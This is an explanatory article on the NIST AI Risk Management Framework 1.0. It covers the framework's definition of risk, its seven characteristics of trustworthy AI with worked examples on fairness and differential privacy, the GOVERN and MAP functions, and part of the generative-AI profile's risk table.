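# The NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0: its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and four core functions

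## What the framework is and how it defines AI risk

The AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 is a voluntary guide for organizations that build, buy or use artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it on 26 January 2023 as NIST AI 100-1. NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical guidance but does not regulate companies. The framework defines AI risk, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and catalogues the results an organization should achieve to keep the risks of its AI systems under control.

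### Origin and form

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the agency then issued a formal request for information, held three workshops, and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The work took 18 months and, according to NIST's AI Resource Center page *AI Risk Management Framework*, drew contributions from more than 240 organizations in industry, universities, civil society and government. NIST's catalogue lists Elham Tabassi as the sole author, but the text came out of that consultation. The framework has to suit banks, hospitals and ten-person start-ups, and it sets no numerical limits.

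The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not inspect or penalize anyone. The framework is not tied to any particular law or sector, so companies can apply it under the rules they already face. Where a regulator or profession has set criteria for risk, NIST advises organizations to follow those criteria.

The framework is also outcome-based, meaning that its entries describe results and let organizations choose how to achieve them. For example, GOVERN 1.6 calls for organizations to have a way to inventory their AI systems and to resource it according to their priorities. Each organization decides what the inventory records, who keeps it and how often it is updated. NIST suggests methods in an online companion, the Playbook, which is also voluntary.

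NIST warns readers not to treat the entries as a checklist or as steps in a fixed order. It expects most users to set up governance first and then start mapping, but they may choose another order, and they should return to earlier work as a system or its surroundings change. They may also skip entries. As a result, a company that has worked through every entry and one that has picked five can both truthfully claim to "use the AI RMF", so a customer or a court can learn very little from the claim alone.

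The framework's core is divided into four functions, which contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. For example, GOVERN is a function, GOVERN 1 is one of its categories, and GOVERN 1.1 is a subcategory of GOVERN 1.

| Function | Work it covers | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN | Policies, responsibilities and culture across the organization | 6 | 19 |
| MAP | The context of a system, its purposes and its possible effects | 5 | 18 |
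| MEASURE | Testing, assessment and monitoring | 4 | 22 |
| MANAGE | Deciding what to do about the risks, and doing it | 4 | 13 |

NIST adds to this core through profiles, which adapt it to a specific use, sector or technology. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a July 2024 profile for generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

### AI systems, risk and harm

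NIST defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, produces outputs that influence real or virtual environments. These systems can operate with varying degrees of autonomy. NIST adapted the definition from an international technical standard and from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy democracies. It is broader than the definition in the 2020 Act, which covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that humans have defined. NIST lists those three only as examples of outputs, so its definition easily covers programs that generate text or images, and it doesn't require humans to set the objectives.

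Risk, in the framework, combines how probable an event is with how large its consequences would be. NIST gives no formula. Many risk managers simply multiply:

risk = probability × magnitude of harm

If risk is probability multiplied by loss, a 10% chance of losing $1 million and a 0.01% chance of losing $1 billion are equal, at $100,000 each. Few companies would treat them alike, since a billion-dollar loss could bankrupt them. NIST defines risk as a function of likelihood and harm but does not specify the function, so organizations can give the rare disaster more weight.

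The framework groups possible harms by whether they affect people, organizations or ecosystems. Harm to people includes harm to an individual's rights, safety or livelihood, discrimination against a group, and damage to democratic participation. An organization can lose money, data or reputation. Ecosystems here include the global financial system and supply chains as well as natural resources. An organization that follows the framework therefore has to consider harm to outsiders, including people who never use the system. NIST also asks organizations to look for ways to increase a system's benefits as well as limit its harms.

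Much of this would hold for any software, but NIST devotes an appendix to how AI differs. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, and a tester can check the program against them. A machine-learning system derives its rules from data, which accounts for most of the differences in the appendix. The data may be out of date or may not represent the situation in which the system will be used. Some tasks have no known right answer, which NIST calls "ground truth", to test against. A change during training, deliberate or not, can fundamentally alter the system's performance. After release, conditions drift away from those in the training data, so the system may need more frequent maintenance than conventional software.

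The size of AI systems adds to these problems, since many contain billions or even trillions of decision points. Developers often take a large, general pre-trained model and adapt it to their own purpose. Such models can raise accuracy, but they also bring more statistical uncertainty, and their failures are harder to predict. Standards for testing AI are less developed than those for other software, and testers may not know what to test. The appendix also lists privacy risks from pooling data, the opacity of many systems, the environmental cost of computation, and side effects that statistical measures miss.

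In NIST's view, the guidance available before 2023 could not adequately manage harmful bias, confront the risks of generative AI, or cover attacks specific to machine learning, such as membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The 2023 framework also does little to address generative AI, which it mentions only a few times in passing. NIST returned to the subject in its 2024 profile.

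### Seven difficulties of measurement

A definition of risk based on probability and magnitude is useful only to people who can estimate both. NIST describes seven difficulties in making these estimates, and cautions that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. The difficulties are easier to follow with a hypothetical example, in which an employer buys a tool from an outside vendor to rank job applicants.

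An employer that buys a hiring tool may struggle to measure its risks, because the vendor may measure risk differently or not disclose its method at all. For example, the vendor might report how often the tool's rankings match recruiters' past choices, while the employer needs to know who would do the job well and how many qualified applicants the tool rejects. Connecting the tool to the employer's own systems can also create risks that the vendor never examined.

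Other risks emerge only once people use the system. Applicants might learn which phrases the tool ranks highly and fill their CVs with them, which could make its rankings worthless within months. NIST recommends tracking these risks and considering ways to measure them, and suggests impact assessments as one aid. The advice is reasonable, but it gives little help to someone who does not yet know what to look for.

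Experts have not agreed on reliable metrics, even for familiar risks. NIST warns that measures can be too simple, that people can game them, and that they may ignore differences between groups. For example, if the ranking tool judges 90% of 1,000 applicants correctly, and 900 of them belong to one group and 100 to another, it could be 93% accurate for the larger group and 63% accurate for the smaller one.

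The result also depends on when in a system's life someone measures the risk. The vendor might test a general model early on and find little to worry about. An employer who then uses it to choose night-shift nurses faces risks that had not yet emerged when the vendor tested it, and may not realize that the vendor didn't have this use in mind.

Laboratory findings may not carry over to daily work. In a trial, recruiters might carefully read the whole ranked list that a hiring tool produces. With 400 applications to get through at work, they may open only the top ten, so the tool in effect rejects the other 390 without human review.

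Inscrutability also makes risk harder to measure. It can come from an opaque model, poor documentation or uncertainty inherent in the system. If nobody can explain why a system ranked an applicant 212th, nobody can tell whether the reason was bad or how often it will recur.

The remaining difficulty is the lack of a human baseline. A tool that replaces or assists human judgement should be compared with the people who did the work before, but the employer may have no record of how accurate or fair its recruiters were. Without that record, it can't tell whether a 10% error rate is better or worse than theirs. NIST adds that such comparisons are hard to make systematic because AI systems perform tasks differently from humans.

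### Tolerance, priorities and when to stop

After estimating a risk, even roughly, an organization must decide whether to accept it. Its risk tolerance is its readiness to bear risk in order to reach its objectives. NIST does not set this level, arguing that acceptable risk depends heavily on the application and on the surrounding laws, policies and norms, all of which change. This is sensible, since no single threshold could suit both a program that compresses video and one that steers a car. Where no established guidelines exist, organizations should define their own "reasonable" tolerance, then use the framework to manage risks against it.

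Organizations use these estimates to set priorities. NIST considers it counterproductive to try to eliminate all risk, because some failures will happen anyway and the attempt wastes resources. The highest risks in a given context call for the most urgent and thorough treatment. A system may deserve higher initial priority if its training data includes sensitive personal information or if its outputs affect people, and both are true of the applicant-ranking tool. A system that interacts only with other machines and was trained on data such as physical measurements may start with lower priority, though NIST advises regular reassessment because it can still have downstream effects on people. Providers should document the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after treatment, so that end users know about it.

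Two statements in the framework seem to contradict each other. NIST writes that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", but a page later it writes that an organization should safely halt the development and deployment of a system that presents unacceptable levels of negative risk until the risks "can be sufficiently managed".

Together, the two statements set an outer limit on risk and leave organizations free within it. NIST gives three instances of unacceptable risk: serious damage is about to happen, severe harm is already under way, or the system carries catastrophic risks. None of these depends on the organization's tolerance. A company that knew its system was doing severe harm, and carried on because its board had a large appetite for risk, would not be following the framework. The statements would also be consistent if each organization decided for itself what "unacceptable"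 means, but that reading doesn't fit NIST's examples, and it would reduce the rule to little more than stopping when an organization passes its own limit.

The limit constrains organizations more in some instances than in others. Whether severe harm is occurring is largely a question of fact, even if people will argue over "severe". The clause about catastrophic risks is much harder to apply, because NIST defines risk as including a probability and the clause does not specify one. If any probability above zero counts, a developer that puts the chance of its model contributing to a mass-casualty attack at one in a million has to stop, and probably nobody could develop an advanced general-purpose model. If the probability must reach some threshold, each organization has to choose its own. One developer might choose one in a thousand and another one in a hundred thousand, and both could cite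 the same sentence in support. NIST also does not define "catastrophic" or explain when such a risk is "sufficiently managed".

Catastrophic risks are the hardest to measure because there are few past catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some contexts while problems in specifying risk tolerance remain unsolved. A cautious developer could take this as a reason to stay out of those contexts, but the wording does not rule out a less cautious developer taking it as permission to go ahead without the framework.

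### AI actors and independent checking

These decisions fall to AI actors, a term NIST takes from the OECD for the organizations and individuals that play an active role in an AI system's life, including those that deploy or operate it. In the hiring case, they include the vendor's engineers, the employer's purchasing department, the recruiters and the executives who answer for the result. NIST's appendix on actors also includes affected individuals and the general public, who may have no active role. It therefore covers a rejected applicant, even though the definition, read strictly, does not. The practical reason for including such people is that organizations should seek out their views.

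The actors share responsibility, but they do not all have the same knowledge. A developer often cannot foresee how customers will use its system, and customers often cannot see how the developer built it.

NIST recommends, as a best practice, that the people who build and use a model be separate from those who verify and validate it. As in financial auditing, the reason is that builders tend to share the assumptions that went into a model and have an interest in its passing. The appendix adds that, ideally, those who verify and validate should also be separate from those who carry out testing and evaluation. The corresponding subcategory, MEASURE 1.3, is more lenient and allows internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, such as colleagues from another team. Even that may be hard for a small company to arrange, and NIST acknowledges that smaller organizations may face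 different challenges from large ones.

### Legal standing

The framework has no legal force of its own, but state legislatures have given it some. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, offers a defence to a company that discovers a violation through its own internal review and otherwise substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized risk management framework. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which covered high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and lending, offered a comparable defence to companies that find and cure a violation and otherwise comply with the framework or a recognized equivalent. The legislature later postponed the act's start to 30 June 2026 amid continuing dispute over its contents. A company relying on the Colorado defence in December 2026 would need to check the current statute to confirm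 that it is in force and on what terms.

As enacted, both laws refer to the latest version of the NIST document, so any revision by NIST may also change what a company must do to qualify for the defence.

### The revision under way

NIST always meant to update the framework, and in 2023 it promised a formal review no later than 2028. It began revising earlier because the White House, in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, told it to eliminate references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST reports this instruction on its web page *Executive Summary*, which in August 2026 carried a notice that a revision was in progress. No public draft seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

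The text of 1.0 offers less to delete than the instruction suggests.

| Subject in the Action Plan | Wording in AI RMF 1.0 | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | The word does not occur | None |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | The full phrase, with "accessibility" added | GOVERN 3; Appendix A |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | Diverse teams, perspectives or demographic diversity | Sections 2 and 5; GOVERN 3.1; MAP 1.2; Appendices A and C |
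| Climate change | The phrase does not occur | None |
| Climate change | Environment, planet, energy or sustainability | Executive Summary; sections 1.1, 1.2.4, 2 and 3.2; MAP 1.1; MEASURE 2.12; Appendix B |

If NIST removes only the named phrases, it must change one category and one list of experts. A broader reading would also affect the advice on who should take part in risk decisions, in GOVERN 3.1 and MAP 1.2, and the assessment of environmental impact in MEASURE 2.12. The Action Plan does not target fairness or harmful bias, although NIST's explanation of fairness uses the word "equity". The entries relevant to an employer testing a hiring tool for discrimination would therefore remain unless NIST goes beyond its instructions.

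A separate executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but it leaves earlier documents unchanged, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). NIST had renamed its general AI page *Super intelligence* by the next day, but the page's menu still used the name "AI Risk Management Framework".

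## Judging a system by the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the third section of the framework, sets out seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. An assessor can use them to decide what to examine in a particular system, which NIST's definition of risk does not specify. NIST warns that neglecting these characteristics can make harm more likely and more severe.

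The definitions of validation, reliability, safety and resilience come from international standards. NIST takes the rest from its own publications or words them itself, but it never defines accountability. The evidence in the table comes mostly from NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook chapter on testing.

| Characteristic | Source of the definition | Question for an assessor | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
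| Valid and reliable | ISO 9000:2015 for validation; ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022 for reliability | Does the system do this job, in this setting, and keep doing it? | Error rates on realistic test data; monitoring after release |
| Safe | ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022 | What happens outside normal conditions, and can someone stop the system in time? | Simulations, stress tests, incident records, response times |
| Secure and resilient | ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, adapted, for resilience; NIST's wording for security | Can the system withstand attacks and accidents, and recover? | Staged attacks ("red-teaming"), downtime, the time an attacker needs to get past a defence |
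| Accountable and transparent | NIST's wording | Who answers for a result, and can the people affected find out and object? | Audit logs, named owners, records of complaints and overrides |
| Explainable and interpretable | NIST's wording | How did the system reach its output, and what does the output mean for the user? | Tests of whether explanations match the model and whether users understand them |
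| Privacy-enhanced | NIST Privacy Framework | What could someone learn about a person from the data or the outputs? | Access controls; measures of how easily someone could single out a record |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | NIST's wording; NIST SP 1270 for the kinds of bias | Who gets worse results, and why? | Error and selection rates by group; checks for inputs that stand in for group membership |

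### Valid and reliable

Validation means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. NIST says both definitions come from the same standard, but it cites a quality-management vocabulary for validation and a trustworthiness vocabulary for reliability.

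Accuracy and robustness also contribute to validity. Accuracy is closeness to the true value, and robustness is the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances. The two can conflict, since tuning a model closely to one hospital's scanner may make it more accurate there but less accurate at other hospitals.

A system can do well on several of these measures and still be useless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a screening program reports that everyone is healthy. The program never crashes and is 99% accurate with any scanner, but it misses every sick patient, so it is not valid for screening. This is why NIST wants assessors to look at false positives and false negatives as well as overall accuracy.

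Validity can also fail because developers measured the wrong thing. NIST gives the example of "hireability," which nobody can observe directly, so the makers of a hiring tool have to use a stand-in. They then need to show that the stand-in measures hireability, a property researchers call construct validity.

In its diagram, NIST shows "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics because it considers validity and reliability necessary for trustworthiness. The reasoning is sound, because even if the hospital encrypted the screening program's records and published its source code, the ten patients would still go undiagnosed.

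### Safe, secure and resilient

A safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. This definition would let a company test a delivery robot only on dry pavements in daylight, define those as its conditions, and call the robot safe even if it slides into traffic on ice. NIST partly addresses this in MEASURE 2.6, the subcategory for safety testing, by also expecting systems to fail safely when they operate beyond their knowledge limits. An assessor should ask who defined the conditions and whether users are likely to stay within them.

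A resilient system can withstand unexpected events, or degrade safely and return to normal. Security includes resilience and adds protection against attackers, so that information stays confidential, data and models stay intact, and the service stays available. A translation service that restarts within a minute of a power cut is resilient, but it is not secure if a competitor can copy its model by sending it enough queries.

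A system can have a security failure even when its operating records look good. In data poisoning, an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data. The finished system may then run for months without downtime or unusual log entries, because it is behaving as it was trained to.

### Transparency, explanation and interpretation

Transparency is the extent to which people who interact with a system can get information about it and its outputs, whether or not they know they are dealing with AI. NIST says that accountability presupposes transparency, but accountability also needs more than published information. For example, a bank might look transparent because it publishes an 80-page description of its lending model, yet nobody answers for its decisions if customers who are refused loans can reach only a call centre with no power to change the outcome.

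NIST draws "accountable and transparent" as a vertical bar beside the other characteristics because it relates to all of them. An assessor needs records to check any claim about accuracy, security or fairness, and a bad finding achieves little unless someone is responsible for acting on it. Transparency does not make a system accurate or fair, but it allows an assessor to find out whether it is. This is difficult with an opaque system and gets harder as the system changes.

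NIST separates three questions that people often run together. Transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why" it made the decision and what that means to the user. Take a customer whose loan application the bank's model rejected:

- **What happened:** the model gave the application 540 points, and the bank's cutoff was 600.
- **How:** the model adds and subtracts points for each input, and it took off 90 for existing debts.
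- **Why:** the customer's debts are high for their income, so the bank expects trouble with repayment.

Many AI researchers use "interpretability" to mean the study of a model's internal workings, which is closer to what NIST calls explainability. A buyer should check which meaning a vendor intends.

An explanation can be clear and plausible but still wrong. The bank's software might give the customer's debts as the reason for a score that depended mostly on the postcode. An assessor can check this by changing the debts, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the score moves as the explanation implies. NIST acknowledges that explanations may not accurately summarize complex systems, and suggests testing whether they are consistent and faithful to the model.

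### Privacy and fairness

NIST defines privacy as the norms and practices that help safeguard human autonomy, identity and dignity. It covers freedom from intrusion and people's control over facts about themselves. AI adds a further privacy risk because a system may infer facts that a person never disclosed.

Removing names from a dataset can seem to protect privacy without doing so. In its draft guidelines on differential privacy, NIST (2023) recounts how Latanya Sweeney, in 1997, matched supposedly anonymous medical records with public voter lists by sex, postal code and date of birth, and identified the records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts. She also found that those three facts were enough to single out 87% of the US population.

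NIST gives no single definition of fairness. It says fairness includes concerns for equality and equity, and that ideas of what is fair vary between cultures and uses. It divides bias into three kinds, all of which can arise without prejudice or intent to discriminate.

Systemic bias comes from the practices of organizations and the wider society. If poor districts have few clinics, for example, their medical records will show less illness than there is. Computational and statistical bias comes from errors in data or calculation, such as training a skin-cancer program mostly on pictures of light skin. Human-cognitive bias comes from how people think, as when a doctor sees the program's answer first and then looks for signs that confirm it. Collecting more pictures of dark skin may reduce the statistical bias, but it won't change the shortage of clinics or the doctor's habits.

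Nor does equal treatment on average guarantee fairness. Suppose 400 people apply for a training scheme, with 100 men and 100 women from each of two ethnic groups:

| Selected out of 100 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 20 |
| Group B | 20 | 40 |

The selection rate is 30% for men and for women, and 30% for each ethnic group. Separate tests by sex and by ethnicity would therefore show no disparity, yet women in group A are selected at half the rate of men in group A. This is why NIST suggests examining overlapping groups too. It also warns that a system with balanced predictions may still be inaccessible to some people with disabilities.

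### What privacy costs a small group

Improving one characteristic can damage another. NIST's examples include giving up predictive accuracy for a model that people can interpret, and losing accuracy by protecting privacy when data are sparse. Differential privacy makes the conflict between privacy and accuracy easy to calculate.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what an organization publishes. The organization usually meets it by adding random noise to the true figures. If D₁ and D₂ are datasets that differ in one person's data, M is the publishing procedure, and S is any set of possible results, the procedure must satisfy:

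Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values give stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, including a person's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, since e^0.1 is roughly 1.105.

To publish a count, an organization can add noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off evenly on both sides. The spread of the noise is the sensitivity divided by ε. Sensitivity is the most that one person's data can change the answer, which is 1 for a simple count. With ε = 0.1, the spread is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10, which for Laplace noise is also the average size of the error.

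One person changes a count by at most 1 whether the group is large or small, so both counts get the same amount of noise, and the relative error is much larger for the small group.

| ε | Average error | Group of 20 | Group of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 people | 50% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1 person | 5% | 0.05% |

With ε = 0.1, there is about a 7% chance that the noise will reduce the count for the group of 20 to zero or below. For the group of 2,000, the chance is practically zero. NIST's draft shows the same pattern in real data from a census district in Massachusetts, where the margin of error for American Indian residents was larger than their number even with ε = 1.

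Raising ε from 0.1 to 1 would cut the average error for the small group to one person, and the draft reports a consensus that values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases. But the values add up when an organization publishes several statistics about the same people. Ten counts at 0.1 each already total 1, so an organization with many figures to release may have to accept more noise in each.

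This affects fairness as well as accuracy, because someone who has only the published figures may be unable to tell whether a system discriminates against the group of 20. An organization can reduce the conflict by letting an auditor see the exact counts in confidence and adding noise only to the published figures, but the public then has to trust the auditor.

The calculation does not determine which ε to choose. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is the final version of the draft, and co-author Gary Howarth said in NIST's announcement that there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness". The framework's position on tradeoffs in general is the same. Analysis can show how large they are, but the choice depends on the values at stake, and organizations should make it openly and be able to justify it.

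### The missing weights and thresholds

NIST writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". It also tells organizations to balance the characteristics, and notes that all seven rarely apply in every setting. These statements can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose an assessor scores two systems from 0 to 10 on each characteristic. System A gets 2 for fairness and 9 for everything else, while system B gets 6 throughout. B is better if the assessor compares their lowest scores (6 to 2), but A is better if the assessor compares their averages (8 to 6). If A's owner decides that fairness does not apply to this use, A's lowest score and average both become 9, so A is better by either measure.

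An organization could reconcile the statements by deciding which characteristics a use requires, setting a minimum for each, and making tradeoffs only above those minimums. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) similarly argues that context determines the right mix of characteristics and can also impose hard constraints. NIST describes no such procedure and provides no minimums or weights. In a public comment on the second draft, Adelin Travers asked NIST to add a sentence saying that organizations should clearly identify the characteristics each application requires, but the final text does not include it.

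*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) objects that an organization can comply fully with the framework and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. One could go further and argue that the framework lets an organization justify almost any result, for example through its choice of fairness measure. Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in one group and 20 in the other can afford the loan. A model that approves exactly those 70 people satisfies "equal opportunity", because qualified applicants have the same chance of approval in both groups, but it fails "demographic parity", which requires equal approval rates. NIST suggests both measures as options, so the bank could run both tests and report only the one it passed.

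NIST leaves the choice of metrics and precise thresholds to human judgement for the same reason that it doesn't set a risk tolerance. Thresholds depend on context and should come from the law, from sector rules or, where those don't specify any, from the user.

This is a good reply where a legislature or regulator has set a limit. Some legislatures have looked to NIST instead. Texas still offers a defence to companies that follow a recognized framework, and Colorado's original AI Act also looked to NIST until the state repealed and replaced it in 2026, as *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) reports. If lawmakers rely on NIST to describe careful management and NIST leaves the thresholds to lawmakers, companies end up choosing their own thresholds.

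Saparning would approve a system only if it reached a set threshold on each of five dimensions: risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability. This strict version of the "weakest characteristic" idea would stop a company from making up for poor human control with high accuracy. But people would still have to choose the thresholds and agree on how to score "alignment" from 0 to 100.

The criticism is largely right, though "almost any result" overstates the problem, since NIST tells organizations to stop when severe harm is occurring. The Playbook suggests that organizations define acceptable limits and record which characteristics they have decided not to measure, and why. These steps meaningfully constrain an organization if it sets its limits before it sees the test results and shows those limits to an outsider, but NIST cannot require it to do either.

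### Large models and agents

Some of the characteristics, such as explainability, are much harder to assess in today's large models. NIST's Playbook lists decision trees, linear models and rule-based systems among inherently explainable methods, and an assessor can trace a small decision tree from input to result. A large language model uses billions of numbers in its calculation, and publishing them all would not help a customer understand why it gave a particular answer. The customer can ask the model for its reasons, but the reply is another output and may not match the calculation behind the answer, so it needs the same testing as any other explanation.

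Even a correct explanation may cover only part of the risk. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) compared a conventional model that scores loan risks with a language-model "copilot" that assists a bank's underwriters. In the study, GPT-5.5 played four roles in a bank and applied the framework to three difficult cases, and a language model scored the 120 responses. The framework fitted the loan-risk model better. With the copilot, risk could also arise from how underwriters relied on its advice, documented it and supervised its use. The study involved no real bank staff, so it is better evidence of gaps in the guidance than of what would happen in a bank.

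Agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, are especially hard to test for safety. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of ten steps has 10 billion possible sequences, so testers can try only a sample. If they run 3,000 independent trials and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. An agent that handles 100,000 tasks a day could still fail almost 100 times a day. This estimate also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and it offers little reassurance about attackers, who look for the cases that testers missed.

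The terms for describing such attacks are also unsettled. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems and ways to mitigate them, with comments open until 18 December. The draft is meant to inform later standards for assessing security. For now, an assessor can report which tasks an agent completed safely and which attacks it resisted, but cannot infer from those results that the agent is safe or secure in general.

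## Setting policy and context: the Govern and Map functions

In the GOVERN and MAP functions, an organization sets the limits that NIST leaves open and finds out what people will use a system for. Both have to happen before anyone can judge the system by the seven characteristics. GOVERN applies to the whole organization, while the other functions usually apply to one system at a time.

In NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the usual order is GOVERN, then MAP, then either MEASURE or MANAGE. An organization might go straight from MAP to MANAGE if mapping alone gives it enough information to decide, for instance by showing that a tool needs data it cannot legally collect. GOVERN never ends, since policies go out of date, and mapping starts again whenever the system or its use changes. An organization would map a hiring tool again, for example, if the vendor replaced the underlying model or a manager started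 using the tool's rankings to decide promotions.

Under GOVERN 1.3, an organization's risk tolerance determines how much risk management it does, but the organization doesn't document that tolerance until MAP 1.5. The simplest solution to this ordering problem is for the board to set a general tolerance first, and for the people who map each system to make it specific enough to test.

### What GOVERN should produce

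Most GOVERN entries describe a condition, such as having policies "in place", so it can be hard to tell when an organization has met one. It helps to check whether the work has produced a document or a decision. NIST doesn't prescribe a format for either.

| Category | Subject | Documents and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1 | Policies and procedures | A list of the laws that apply (1.1); a schedule for reviewing the process (1.5); an inventory of AI systems (1.6); a retirement procedure (1.7) |
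| GOVERN 2 | Accountability | A chart of who does what (2.1); training records (2.2); a named executive who answers for risk decisions (2.3) |
| GOVERN 3 | Workforce diversity and human oversight | A list of who takes part in risk decisions (3.1); rules on what people decide and what they leave to the AI (3.2) |
| GOVERN 4 | Risk culture | A record of each system's risks and possible effects (4.2); a procedure for reporting incidents (4.3) |
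| GOVERN 5 | Outside engagement | A way for outsiders to give feedback (5.1); decisions on which feedback should change the system (5.2) |
| GOVERN 6 | Third parties | Terms for vendors (6.1); a fallback plan for high-risk outside systems (6.2) |

The inventory is a good place to start, because an organization can't manage systems it doesn't know it has. The retirement procedure is easy to forget. An employer that drops a hiring tool can cancel the subscription quickly, but it still has to decide what the vendor does with the applicants' data and how recruiters will review the next 400 applications.

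GOVERN 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk. NIST does not say that this must be one person, but if a committee approves a system, each member can blame the others. The responsible executive also needs the power to stop a purchase.

GOVERN 3.2 covers the roles of people who work with AI systems or oversee them, but it is in GOVERN 3, the category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. A company that skips GOVERN 3 because it already has a diversity policy would also skip the rules on human oversight. Deleting the category in a revision of the framework would remove those rules for everyone. MAP 3.5 depends on them because it calls for each system's oversight to follow the policies set under GOVERN.

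Culture is harder to document, because a company can claim the "critical thinking and safety-first mindset" that GOVERN 4.1 calls for without having it. Incident reports are better evidence. If nobody has reported a problem with any AI system in two years, staff may be afraid to report problems or may not know how.

GOVERN 5.2 refers to "adjudicated" feedback, meaning that someone has considered a complaint and decided what response it merits. GOVERN 6 may be the most valuable category for a company that buys its AI, because a buyer has far more bargaining power before signing a contract than after. If the employer wants the vendor's test results, or notice before the vendor changes the model, it should have the contract require them.

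An organization can have all these documents and still change nothing. Suppose a company's policy requires approval for every AI purchase, but a recruiter buys a $50-a-month AI subscription on a company card. The tool never enters the inventory, so nobody reviews it. NIST acknowledges that using the framework will not by itself produce the culture or incentives that risk management needs. An executive can check for this problem by comparing the inventory with software invoices and asking when the policy last delayed or changed a purchase.

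### Choosing among the 72 subcategories

The Playbook explains each subcategory and suggests actions. On GOVERN 1.1, for example, NIST's *Govern* notes that some laws require documentation and disclosure, and that the requirements differ between uses. For mapping, NIST suggests recording what users and operators expect of a system and how changes to it could alter its effects. Organizations can build their own guidance from the suggestions they choose. But the Playbook is much longer than the framework, so it helps more with carrying out a subcategory than with deciding which ones to skip.

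For that decision, an organization can write two profiles. A current profile describes how it manages AI risk now, and a target profile describes the results it wants. The gaps between them become a work plan. NIST provides no template, but part of an employer's comparison might look like this:

| Subcategory | Current | Target |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.6 | A list of software licences that doesn't mark which products use AI | An inventory with an owner for each AI system |
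| GOVERN 2.3 | Each department head decides alone | One executive approves any system that affects applicants or staff |
| GOVERN 6.1 | The vendor's standard contract | A contract that includes test results and notice of model changes |
| MAP 1.5 | No stated tolerance | A written limit before any testing |

Small organizations need to be able to choose which subcategories to apply. If each subcategory took four hours, all 72 would take 288 hours, or more than seven weeks of one person's working time, and much of the work would need repeating. Unlike a large bank, a ten-person company has no risk department to do this, and it would probably have ignored the whole framework if NIST had required every subcategory.

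The same permission lets a company skip the subcategories most likely to reveal problems. NIST asks organizations to document the risks they will not measure (MEASURE 1.1), but not the subcategories they skip. A target profile partly fills this gap, because readers can see which subcategories are missing and ask why.

The number of employees is also a poor guide to how much harm a company can do, since ten people with a ranking tool can screen 50,000 applicants. It makes more sense to cut the list according to how the system could harm people. A ten-person employer could reasonably fit most of GOVERN on two pages and make the owner responsible for all of it. But if it uses a hiring tool, it should keep the MAP entries on purpose, risk tolerance, human oversight and likely impacts (1.1, 1.5, 3.5 and 5.1), because without them it can't tell whether the tool is doing harm.

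### Profiles for technologies and sectors

Other profiles adapt the framework to one use, sector or technology. NIST gives a hiring profile as an example, but its overview page does not list one, so an employer has to work from the framework's general text.

NIST published its first such profile, on generative AI, on 26 July 2024. President Biden had required it in an October 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but NIST still offers the profile. It suggests more than 200 actions for dealing with 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

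| Risk | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False statements that the system presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, or encouragement of self-harm |
| Data privacy | Leaks or misuse of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Heavy use of energy and other resources |
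| Harmful bias or homogenization | Unfair results, or outputs that are too much alike |
| Human-AI configuration | Trusting a system too much, or treating it as a person |
| Information integrity | Large-scale production of false or misleading content |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and new ways to attack the system itself |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works or trade secrets |
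| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Includes sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent |
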